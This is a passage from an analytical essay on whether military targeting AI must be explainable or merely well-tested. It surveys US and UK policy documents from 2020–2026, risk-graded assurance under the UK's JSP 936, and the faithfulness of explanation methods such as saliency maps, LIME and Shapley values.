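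Wood's alternative is demanding. He wants a dedicated handler for each system, or for a small group of linked systems, and ideally the handler and the system would train together. He also assumes that armed forces review new weapons as Article 36 requires, look hard for faults, and field systems that do not learn after deployment. His argument does not support an army that uses an opaque system without the handlers and the testing.

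Wood supports his emphasis on handlers with the case of Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood thinks the ship's Aegis combat system was not opaque in principle and that engineers could probably make it explainable with current methods. He attributes the disaster to the crew's overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. The case shows that an explainable system can still contribute to a disaster. It is weaker evidence that a good test record is enough, because the Navy had also tested Aegis.

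### Errors that nobody understands

Critics object that people cannot foresee or correct errors they do not understand. Wood and Rebera, who defend the use of opaque systems, illustrate the problem with a security service whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviewer watches the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. If the same software were in an autonomous weapon, no one would review its decision before it attacked. Users also cannot reliably avoid such errors by restricting where they deploy the weapon, because they "may not even know what mistakes could occur, or why".

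If engineers do not know why the classifier flagged the timber lorry, they may also fail to correct the fault. They might retrain the classifier on more pictures of timber lorries, for example, and leave it just as sensitive to wheel ruts.

Defenders of this view reply to the point about foresight that users need to know when errors occur, and that knowing why they occur is only one way to find out. The officer in the previous section who learned about the sawmill could take extra care on working days without knowing how the classifier works. Testers can also photograph the same lorry on mud and on tarmac and see whether the score changes.

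Wood largely concedes the point about correction and says that explanations belong in the workshop, where they make troubleshooting quicker and more effective. If the engineers still cannot find the cause of a failure, the army can withdraw the classifier or stop using it in the conditions where it failed.

Wood and Rebera add that trained human judgment can partly make up for what users do not know. An experienced officer may notice a reason not to attack that no programmer thought to include. But they still require users to have "minimal sufficient knowledge" of how the system functions. They also suggest treating judgment as a finite resource. On that view, an officer who must approve two hundred targets in a shift may have little judgment left for the last fifty.

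An officer's judgment gives the most protection when the officer looks at every target. With a loitering munition that strikes by itself, that judgment can affect only the decision to launch. The reply is therefore weakest for an autonomous weapon in conditions that nobody thought to test, which is also where the objection is strongest. How often a weapon meets such conditions depends partly on how much a finite number of tests can establish.

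Wood's concession about engineers also narrows his disagreement with Kwik and Van Engers, who also want engineers to warn users of a system's weaknesses. The remaining dispute is over a system that has done well in thorough tests but whose engineers cannot say how it works. Wood would let a skilled handler use it, while Kwik and Van Engers's objection to fully opaque systems may rule it out.

### American policy up to 2025

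The US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "traceable", relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and the department must use "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". "Reliable" requires testing within well-defined uses. "Governable" requires the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles require both understanding and performance, and do not rank one above the other.

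In June 2022 the department published an implementation pathway that gave its offices specific tasks under these principles. One aim was to build "warfighter trust" through training and a testing framework that included real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback. This kind of trust is closer to Wood's idea because it comes more from experience of how a system performs than from reading the reasons it gives.

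Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023, sets rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive also requires realistic testing against adaptive adversaries, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. As Wood notes, it names explainability as a relevant factor. So the department had not chosen performance over explanation. However, the directive covers weapons, so it would probably not apply to the officer's ranked list.

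### What changed in 2026

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth put speed first and treated slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid uses that the law allows. This language is relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. It covers what the military may do with a system and does not specify how well anyone must understand it. But if the law is the main limit on use, whether the law already requires that understanding becomes more important.

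In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without telling the public. Bloomberg reviewed the document and described it in a June report carried by NDTV. The doctrine anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These passages come from a chapter on the future of targeting and do not authorise such systems now.

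The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. An appendix adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Outsiders cannot easily check how these statements fit together, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

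President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates under law and policy. Its accountability section addresses censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy, but the summary mentions no duty to explain or document a decision to attack. The memorandum rescinded President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 and ordered new policy on governing AI in national security systems.

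| Duty | Earlier basis | Position after the 2026 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | "Reliable" (2020) and the 2023 directive | Kept, with common test methods ordered within 120 days |
| Human judgment over force | 2023 directive | Kept for the time being, with the directive due for revision |
| Ability to switch a system off | "Governable" (2020) | Partly recast as "steerable" and "controllable", with a new ban on supplier interference |
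| Auditable methods and informed personnel | "Traceable" (2020) | Absent from the memorandum's four required properties, but not expressly repealed |
| Suppliers' own limits on lawful use | Individual contracts | Dropped in favour of "any lawful use" |
| Biden-era governance policy | 2024 memorandum | Rescinded, with a replacement ordered |

The 2023 directive still ties AI in weapons to the 2020 principles, so the absence of "traceable" from the list does not repeal it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under a Pentagon instruction on software that took effect on 8 September, development teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. For proprietary work, suppliers of AI coding services must let designated officials audit and monitor how those services are used. If a contractor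 used an AI model to write part of the ranking program, these records would identify the model but would not help anyone find out why the classifier gave the lorry 0.91.

A government that relied on performance in place of explanation would need to do more testing of weapons under realistic conditions. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office does this testing.

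None of these documents contains the philosophers' stronger claim that explanations are of little use to people in combat. The administration wants reliable systems, quick adoption and freedom from suppliers' restrictions, but has not offered a theory of when a commander may trust an opaque machine. Its emphasis on speed also conflicts with Wood's advice. The January strategy aimed to put new commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release, which would leave a handler little time to learn how a model behaves.

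### The overdue directive and the unfinished bill

The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon appears not to have published an update by early December. It may have approved one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine, so officials may no longer be using the 2023 text.

Even the scope of an update is disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a basic disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. A narrower definition would exempt more systems from the directive's reviews.

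The Pentagon is preparing a new command to run these systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets dates of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Vincent also reports milestones for guidance to the forces and talks with Congress, but no date for a revised directive.

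On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The draft would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The military would also have to keep what the Arms Control Association describes as "records of target selection data and logic" and set up a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would ban AI and autonomous systems from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

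The bill also used the phrase "ultimate human responsibility". In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) trace the phrase to a provision from Senator Mark Kelly. The committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The requirement to record "logic" would need interpretation. For the loitering munition, it could mean logging the model version, the score and the threshold of 0.9. That would make the attack traceable without explaining the score. If Congress meant the reasons for the score, the army would need explanations that its engineers may not be able to give.

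The defence bill then ran into a dispute about the war in Iran. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July and that the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. In the November elections Democrats won control of both chambers for the next Congress. Lawmakers were still negotiating a final version after the vote, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the year's defence spending to "get resolved at the same time", as quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The Senate committee's AI provisions therefore remained proposals, and it was unclear whether the duty to record how weapons select their targets would survive the negotiations.

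## The view that requirements should rise with risk

The arguments about understanding and tested performance mostly concern weapons, but armies also use machine-learning systems to forecast how many brake pads they will need. Supporters of the third view, proportionate assurance, would require more explanation, record-keeping and approval for systems that could do more harm. Britain and Australia have made this official policy.

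### Why a single standard fails

Suppose an army has 100 office tools, two targeting tools, and enough reviewers for 1,020 working days of review a year. Dividing the time equally gives each tool ten days, which is generous for a program that sorts leave requests but far too little for one that nominates targets. If the reviewers instead spend five days on each office tool, they have 260 days for each targeting tool.

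The army could require 260 days of review for every tool, but it would need 26 times as many reviewers. Without them, most office tools would wait for years, and clerks would keep doing the work by hand. A single standard for all tools is therefore likely to settle near the amount of review that is practical for the leave-request program, which would leave the targeting tools under-examined.

Mistakes also differ in whether anyone can undo them. A supply clerk who doubts a forecast can phone the workshop and change the order next week. Nobody can reverse a strike, so an officer deciding on one has a much stronger claim to reasons, warnings and time. The legal concerns differ too. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) leave logistics, health services and personnel management out of *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, their study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.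 They explain that AI in military operations raises concerns under international law that most support uses do not.

Grading requirements by risk determines how much evidence an army should gather, but not what kind. For the loitering munition, the army still has to decide whether thorough testing is enough or whether someone must also understand how the classifier works.

### How the British directive works

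The most detailed public example is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. It is an internal directive, not a statute, and uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended practice. In a cover note, the ministry describes much of the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

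A project team first checks whether the directive applies. It covers decision support, logistics planning and object recognition in surveillance, but not search engines, predictive text or common office assistants whose output carries little risk. It would cover both the launcher classifier and a spare-parts forecast.

The team then applies five principles, which require it to assess the system's effects on people, make named humans responsible, ensure appropriate understanding, reduce bias and unintended harm, and show that the system is reliable and secure. These principles apply at every level of risk, though what satisfies them varies with the use.

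Next comes an ethical risk assessment, which the team must carry out at the start and repeat when a material change in scope or outputs suggests a different level of risk. The team rates each use of the AI by how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The rating reflects residual risk, which is what remains if the safeguards are in place and working as intended. It decides who must approve the project:

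- For critical or severe risk, approval comes from the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally from ministers.
- For major risk, it comes from a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committees that examine military requirements and investments.
- For moderate or minor risk, it comes from the part of the ministry that runs the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision.

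A cheap program can therefore reach a minister even if its budget alone would not require it. This is sensible, because a classifier can cost far less than an aircraft and still contribute to many more strikes. The ministry also gives special attention to AI "in kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force, and to novel or contentious uses.

The team has to produce evidence as well as a rating. It must analyse the hazards AI introduces, record where the data came from, and keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification. It must define the conditions in which the AI has performed acceptably, and monitor performance and conditions once the system is in use. For risks rated major or higher, it should also record why it chose AI over existing technology. Any model for real-world use must come with the information others need to judge its risks, which should include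 its assumptions and known errors.

The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook with templates for some of these records. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes "model cards", which set out a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and "system cards", which do the same for the larger system around it. For the launcher classifier, the model card might report that the classifier confuses launchers and timber lorries. The system card would also have to cover the ranking program and the officer's screen.

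Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers make sure that suitable processes exist, but they do not test or certify systems themselves. Each part's executive board must also send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have appointed such an officer and describes the whole effort as being at "a formative stage".

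### Who has to understand what

JSP 936 requires the team to identify the groups that deal with a system and work out how much each needs to know to act responsibly. These groups may include designers, operators, regulators, civilians and allied forces.

The engineers would need to know how the launcher classifier was trained and where it fails. The officer would need to know that about two flags in three are wrong, that it performs worse at dusk and that timber lorries often cause false alarms. The senior civil servant who approves the project would need to know how much risk remains and how good the evidence is. People in the district might learn very little, because the directive lets the ministry withhold information for reasons of security, privacy or intellectual property. If it does so, it should find another way to give people sufficient understanding.

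None of this guarantees a reason for each output. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that explaining an individual decision in human terms can be "difficult or impossible", and adds, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Britain's principle of "understanding" is therefore quite close to Wood's position when applied to a single score.

The ministry still wants explanations where possible. Its directive says models should be transparent, explain their outputs and give measures of uncertainty that each audience can follow. But this is not mandatory, so a team could field an opaque classifier if it managed the risk and the right person approved it. The directive therefore does not guarantee that a British officer can find out why the lorry scored 0.91.

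### Brake pads and launchers under the same rules

Suppose the army uses learned systems for two jobs involving vehicles. One forecasts how many brake pads its own lorries will need next month. The other combines the launcher classifier with the ranking program to nominate vehicles for strikes.

A bad forecast leaves lorries idle in the workshop or brake pads unused on a shelf. Somebody will probably notice within weeks, and mechanics will still inspect the brakes before a lorry goes out. The residual risk is probably minor or moderate, so the Army itself could approve the forecasting system. The system that nominates targets would probably rate as severe or critical, because a bad nomination can get a family killed within minutes.

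These ratings are guesses. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for teams that develop AI with the ministry, states that Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, is not publicly available. Outsiders can see who approves each level of risk but not the full method teams use to determine the level.

A reasonable reading of the public part would call for roughly this evidence:

| Evidence | Spare-parts forecast | Target nomination |
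|---|---|---|
| Reason for using AI | A short note comparing it with the clerks' method | A recorded comparison with analysts working unaided, agreed by the senior approver |
| Tests | A trial on last year's orders | Independent images from the district, including dusk, decoys and timber lorries |
| Limits on use | The lorry types and climates in the data | The district, season, light and camera, with a safe response outside those limits |
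| Understanding | The clerk knows when forecasts tend to be poor | The officer knows the error rates and common causes of false flags, and engineers investigate new ones |
| Records | Data source, model version and orders | The same for the model, plus each frame, score, rank, officer, decision and time taken |
| Legal checks | Ordinary purchasing and data rules | Legal advice from the start, and a weapons review where one applies |
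| Checks in service | A monthly comparison of forecast and actual use | Frequent checks on errors, enemy deception and officers' decisions, with power to withdraw the system |

The ministry also allows a team to argue that an AI system is no riskier than what it replaces. The comparison is simple for brake pads. If the clerks ran out during four months of last year and the program would have run out during three, the program is at least as good.

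The same argument can mislead when applied to targets. Suppose analysts nominate ten vehicles a month and are wrong about one, while the program nominates a hundred and is wrong about ten. The error rate is the same, but the program makes ten times as many wrong nominations. Unless officers become much better at catching them, more civilians will die. The army has to compare total harm as well as accuracy, and it may not know how often its analysts were wrong.

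### What other defence texts demand

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) applies to both office tools and weapons. It requires controls "proportionate to likely and potential consequences, including unintended outcomes". An Accountable Officer must document and accept each system's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them before handing the system to another Accountable Officer.

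Australia's unusual definition of "explainable" says that the AI's function and the relationship between its inputs and outputs "must be traceable", and that the technology must allow meaningful human-machine interaction. An ordinary log of each strike might satisfy this wording, but a stricter reading could require tracing how the AI derived its score from the drone frame. The policy does not specify which reading is correct.

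The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a white paper by experts from industry, universities and defence ministries, who offer it as "food for thought". They define explainability more ambitiously, as the ability to explain how a system arrived at an output, and say it is important to be clear "why an AI algorithm took a certain decision". They list predictability and traceability as separate properties. They also propose that buyers carry out a technical risk assessment before the critical design review, while engineers can still change the design. The assessment would attach measurable properties to each risk so that later trials could show whether the safeguards worked.

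NATO pairs explainability with traceability in a single principle. The British ministry says its own principles align closely with NATO's, and reported in 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. In September 2025, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain published *Responsible by Design*, which gives governments strategic guidance. Goussac and Boulanin cite it as an example of growing agreement that states should put their high-level principles into practice.

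| Text | Demand | Binding force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Relevant people must appropriately understand systems and their outputs | Binding on ministry staff, with many clauses only recommended | Risk owners, approvers and senior officers inside the ministry |
| NATO principles | Explainability and traceability, which Goussac and Boulanin read as adequate understanding of capabilities, limits and outputs | Policy commitment | Allies, with a NATO certification standard in development |
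| Australian Department of Defence | A traceable function and relationship between inputs and outputs | Departmental policy | Accountable Officers, with parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General overseeing the department |
| European Defence Agency | An explanation of how the system determines an output | None | Ministries that choose to adopt the proposals |
| Global Commission | Action by states on agreed principles | None | States that choose to follow the guidance |

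The difference between the British and European definitions matters most for the officer. A classifier with excellent test results but no explanation for individual scores could satisfy the British ministry but would not meet the European Defence Agency's definition. Of the two texts, only the British one binds anyone who might deploy the classifier.

### Counting principles and writing contracts

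Goussac and Boulanin compared nine texts from 2019 to 2025. Four come from national governments, one from the European Parliament and one from NATO, and the other three are international declarations. Their table shows how many texts refer to each group of principles:

- Reliability, safety and security appear in eight, as do traceability, explainability and understanding.
- Responsibility and accountability appear in seven.
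- Effects on humans, equitability and reducing bias appear in six.
- Lawfulness appears in five.
- Governability, which includes clearly defined uses and safeguards against unintended behaviour, appears in four.
- A distinct human role appears in three.

The count is a better measure of shared vocabulary than of agreement between governments. It groups traceability, explainability and understanding together, so it counts a duty to keep logs with a duty to give reasons. The low figure for lawfulness is also misleading. Britain treats legal duties as binding but leaves lawfulness out of its five principles because it deals with those duties separately.

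Goussac and Boulanin want governments to write the principles into procurement, the process by which armed forces specify, buy and accept equipment. They argue that buyers and suppliers often settle how interpretable a system will be, and how people will oversee it, before any soldier uses it. Suppliers also need to know what to build. Some of the work the principles call for, such as testing and legal review, already takes place during procurement.

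Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation requirements and test protocols. A contract for the launcher classifier could then set a maximum rate of false flags by day and require the supplier to deliver the test images with the results. The army would still need its own testers or trusted outsiders, because a supplier's promise is not independent evidence. Goussac and Boulanin also warn that close collaboration can let companies shape what armies think they need.

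Britain has adopted part of this approach. The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in October 2025 that AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standards as AI the ministry develops itself, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). But Goussac and Boulanin find that the ministry's 2024 procurement model does not explain how its commitment to responsible AI will affect purchases. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that faster purchasing does not necessarily address what is different about AI, and recommends contracts that fit how AI works.

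The United States has a similar gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) worked through a hypothetical targeting program and found that it could move from planning to execution without a fixed check that meaningful human oversight was technically possible.

### Whether "appropriate" can excuse anything

Critics of graded requirements can point out that such requirements leave much to judgement, so an army in a hurry could call almost any amount of testing appropriate. Under JSP 936, teams provide "appropriate" understanding, monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and arrange "context-appropriate" human involvement. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may tailor it if they assess and manage the extra risk.

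Using residual risk makes this worse. If the team assumes officers will catch 95 per cent of the classifier's 20 false flags, it will expect one wrong strike. If officers actually catch half, there will be ten. The lower estimate could move the project down a level, so that it no longer goes to the senior official who would have asked harder questions. People who want approval therefore have a reason to be optimistic about the safeguards.

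Defenders can reply that no single number suits both brake pads and missiles. The laws of war also depend on judgement, since they require "feasible" precautions. But an army can fix the limits for each use before testing begins. If a named official has signed a limit of 2 per cent false flags by day, the team cannot later decide that 5 per cent is appropriate without someone signing the change. The team should also have to support its figure for the officers' catch rate with trials, as it does for the classifier.

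JSP 936 also contains some firmer rules. The ministry must not adopt AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk, and where severe harm is occurring, it must halt development or use until it can manage the risk. People still have to judge when those conditions apply, so the rules limit their discretion but don't remove it.

The ministry may find that hard to do. In a 2026 report, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI. According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they regard the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. The reply to the critics is therefore convincing only if an army turns "appropriate" into specific limits and lets someone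 independent check the results against them.

### When advice becomes a decision

A risk rating that was right at approval can also become wrong as the way people use the system changes. Suppose officers at first spend four minutes reviewing each entry in the ranked list, but six months later spend only twenty seconds because the war has sped up and they have grown used to the software. The software is still officially decision support, but in practice it now selects most of the targets.

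JSP 936 has several safeguards against this. The ministry rates each use rather than the software in general, so moving the classifier from an archive to a target list would require a new rating. Teams must manage risk throughout a system's life and re-examine human control when the context of use changes. They should also identify how much the AI's advice influences operators and what other sources of information operators could use.

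These safeguards work best when somebody makes a visible change. In the example, the classifier, the list and the district stay the same, and only the officers' habits change. The directive requires a new assessment after a material change in scope or outputs, but a commander could honestly believe that neither had materially changed. Ordinary monitoring might also miss the change in habits, because the classifier would be performing exactly as it did in its tests.

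The army can deal with this by monitoring the officers as well as the software. Since about 20 of the classifier's 29 flags per thousand vehicles are false, officers who check carefully should reject around two thirds of the flags. If they reject only three of the 29, at least 17 of their approvals are wrong. This check works only while launchers remain about the same proportion of the district's vehicles.

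Rejection rates don't prove that officers are checking carefully, since tired officers might reject entries at random. During exercises, the army could also add lorries known to be carrying timber to the list and count how many the officers approve. It could set a limit on these approvals and a minimum time for each decision in advance, and suspend the system when officers breach either. If officers still approve most of the entries on the list, the army should rate it by the same standard as a weapon that selects its own targets.

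## Can a learned model be explained truthfully, and at what cost in accuracy?

Under graded requirements, the systems that could do the most harm need the best explanations, but this protects nobody if the explanations are false. An officer who reads that a classifier responded to launch tubes, when it actually responded to wheel ruts, is worse off than one who knows that nobody can explain its output. And if engineers can explain only less accurate models, requiring explanations will mean more false flags or more missed launchers.

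Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Engineers can train an opaque network and then add explanations of its outputs. This leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, but the explanations may not be faithful. Engineers can instead build an interpretable model, whose steps people can follow, and accept whatever accuracy it reaches.

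### How the main methods work

A heat map colours the parts of an image that affected the score most. The simplest kind uses a gradient, as training does, but the computer now holds the parameters fixed. It works out ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the launcher score S would change if each pixel x changed slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several refinements. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image x̄, such as a black square, fades the real image in and adds up the gradients along the way:

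IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, a 2025 study, describes software that classifies the ships in a periscope scan as military or civilian. The software gives an uncertain result for one whaling ship, and a heat map shows the operator that a harpoon raised the military score and the rigging raised the civilian one. But a heat map marks only locations. If it marks the bed of a lorry, for example, the operator still has to guess whether the shape, texture or brightness of that patch mattered.

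LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the network with a simple formula that is roughly right for one image. The engineer divides the drone frame into patches, makes hundreds of copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each. A computer then fits a weighted sum to the scores:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ

Here zⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is grey. Copies that resemble the original count for more. A large weight wⱼ means that hiding patch j lowers the score a lot. The formula approximates the network well only for images close to that frame. A formula that matched the network on every image would be about as complicated as the network.

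A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For the lorry, painting out the cylinders might lower the score from 0.91 to 0.30. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) applies the idea to medical images, using a network that generates pictures. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the altered picture through the classifier. But many different changes may lower the score, and the one the engineer finds may not be the one that matters in the field.

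Other researchers study the numbers inside the network. Every layer produces a long list of them for each image, and a pattern in that list may correspond to something people recognise, such as a cylinder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. People or software then name each feature based on the images in which it is strongest. The name is a hypothesis, because a feature labelled "cylinder" may also respond to drainpipes or stacked logs.

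### One output, two divisions of credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the change in the model's confidence. If N is the set of all n inputs and v(S) is the confidence when the model has only the inputs in S, the credit for input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S ⊆ N that leaves out i

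The formula adds input i to every possible combination of the others, notes how much the confidence rises each time, and takes a weighted average. Suppose a different launcher classifier uses two inputs, a heat reading and the vehicle's shape. Its confidence is 0.10 with neither, 0.40 with heat alone, 0.30 with shape alone and 0.90 with both. With two inputs, each weight is one half, so

heat = ½(0.40 − 0.10) + ½(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.45

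shape = ½(0.30 − 0.10) + ½(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.35

The credits add up to 0.80, which is the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. An officer would conclude that heat mattered somewhat more than shape.

But a classifier that expects two inputs cannot run on one, so the engineer has to fill in the missing one. Suppose the figures above came from using an average over all vehicles. The engineer could instead use values typical of vehicles that resemble this one in the remaining input. Vehicles shaped like launchers usually run hot, so shape alone now gives 0.60. Most hot vehicles in the district are ordinary lorries, so heat alone gives only 0.20.

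| Inputs available | Gap filled with overall average | Gap filled from similar vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Heat alone | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Shape alone | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Credit to heat | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Credit to shape | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The classifier, lorry and final confidence are the same in both columns, but shape now gets three times as much credit as heat. The arithmetic is correct in both columns.

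Engineers often justify Shapley values by citing a theorem that no other method satisfies a set of reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the theorem loses its meaning because the formula can be applied to a model in many ways, with very different results. Some versions give credit to inputs that the model does not use. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) works through a case in which a model gives an input a weight of zero. When engineers fill in missing inputs with values from similar cases, that input gets as much credit as one the model uses, because the two tend to rise and fall together.

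*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point, so the choice of zero, the mean or the median to replace a missing value can fundamentally change how much credit each input receives. A contract that requires "Shapley explanations" therefore leaves the supplier free to choose among several answers. To be enforceable, it would have to specify how to replace missing values.

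### Tests of faithfulness

Nobody knows the correct explanation for why a real network gave a particular score, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Adebayo and colleagues used two randomisation tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that depends on that learning should change. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same.

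In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, but some of its heat maps still highlighted the object clearly. They also showed that an edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces images strikingly similar to some heat maps. An officer who trusts a heat map because it outlines the lorry may be seeing little more than the lorry's edges.

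*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the task. When it used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided BackProp passed. A failure may therefore reflect the choice of images as well as the method. Passing proves only that a map depends on the network in some way, not that the map is right.

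Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared methods with each other. They applied six, including LIME and an estimate of Shapley values, to models trained on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. One of their measures is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

agreement = |topₖ(A) ∩ topₖ(B)| / k

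A stricter measure also requires each shared feature to have the same rank. On news articles, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on this measure. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and the Shapley estimate agreed well, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. When individual pixels were compared, two of the gradient methods had a correlation of only 0.001, so two engineers could give the officer practically unrelated maps of which pixels mattered in the same image of a lorry.

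Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had run into such disagreements. When they later showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that the methods agree more, but an inspector then learns less from finding that two methods agree. Two methods can also agree because they share a fault, as LIME and the Shapley estimate might, since both work by hiding parts of the input.

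### Changing the picture to check the reason

A better test is to check whether removing the parts a map marks changes the score more than removing other parts, as it should if the map is right. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases in photographs, ran this test on 200 images and compared the maps with random ones. It also darkened each photograph so that mainly the parts marked by its map stayed visible. Confidence then fell by an average of 41.5 per cent with Grad-CAM and 61.6 per cent with a variant of it. Either the maps left out much of what the network used, or the darkened photographs looked so unlike the training images that the network handled them badly. The test can't distinguish between these causes, but it does rank the methods.

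In *Aperture*, Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026) describe a system that classifies industrial sites in satellite images. It scores each image for parts that a person would name, such as a chimney or a cooling tower, and averages those scores. They used image editing to erase three characteristic parts, one after another, from each of 90 images. The score for the correct type fell by an average of 0.04 after the first removal and 0.43 after the third. When the same model classified the sites directly, the score fell by 0.36 after the third removal. For iron and steel works, however, the part-based score fell by only 0.06 after all three removals. Other parts may have kept the score up, or the model may still have detected the erased parts.

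For military targets, the clearest evidence comes from MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained an ordinary opaque network on these images and reached 99.1 per cent accuracy. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained the same kind of network on the thin border of ground that remained. This second network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

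This shows that the ground reveals the vehicle, much as the wheel ruts did in the launcher photographs. It does not prove that the network trained on full images uses the ground, because Shaya trained a separate network on the borders. Earlier work that he reviews provides stronger evidence. When Belloni and colleagues removed the background from the images given to an already trained classifier, its accuracy dropped from 98 to 33 per cent. Masking the vehicle instead reduced accuracy to 27 per cent. Heiligers and Huizing had used Grad-CAM on a similar network and found that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles.

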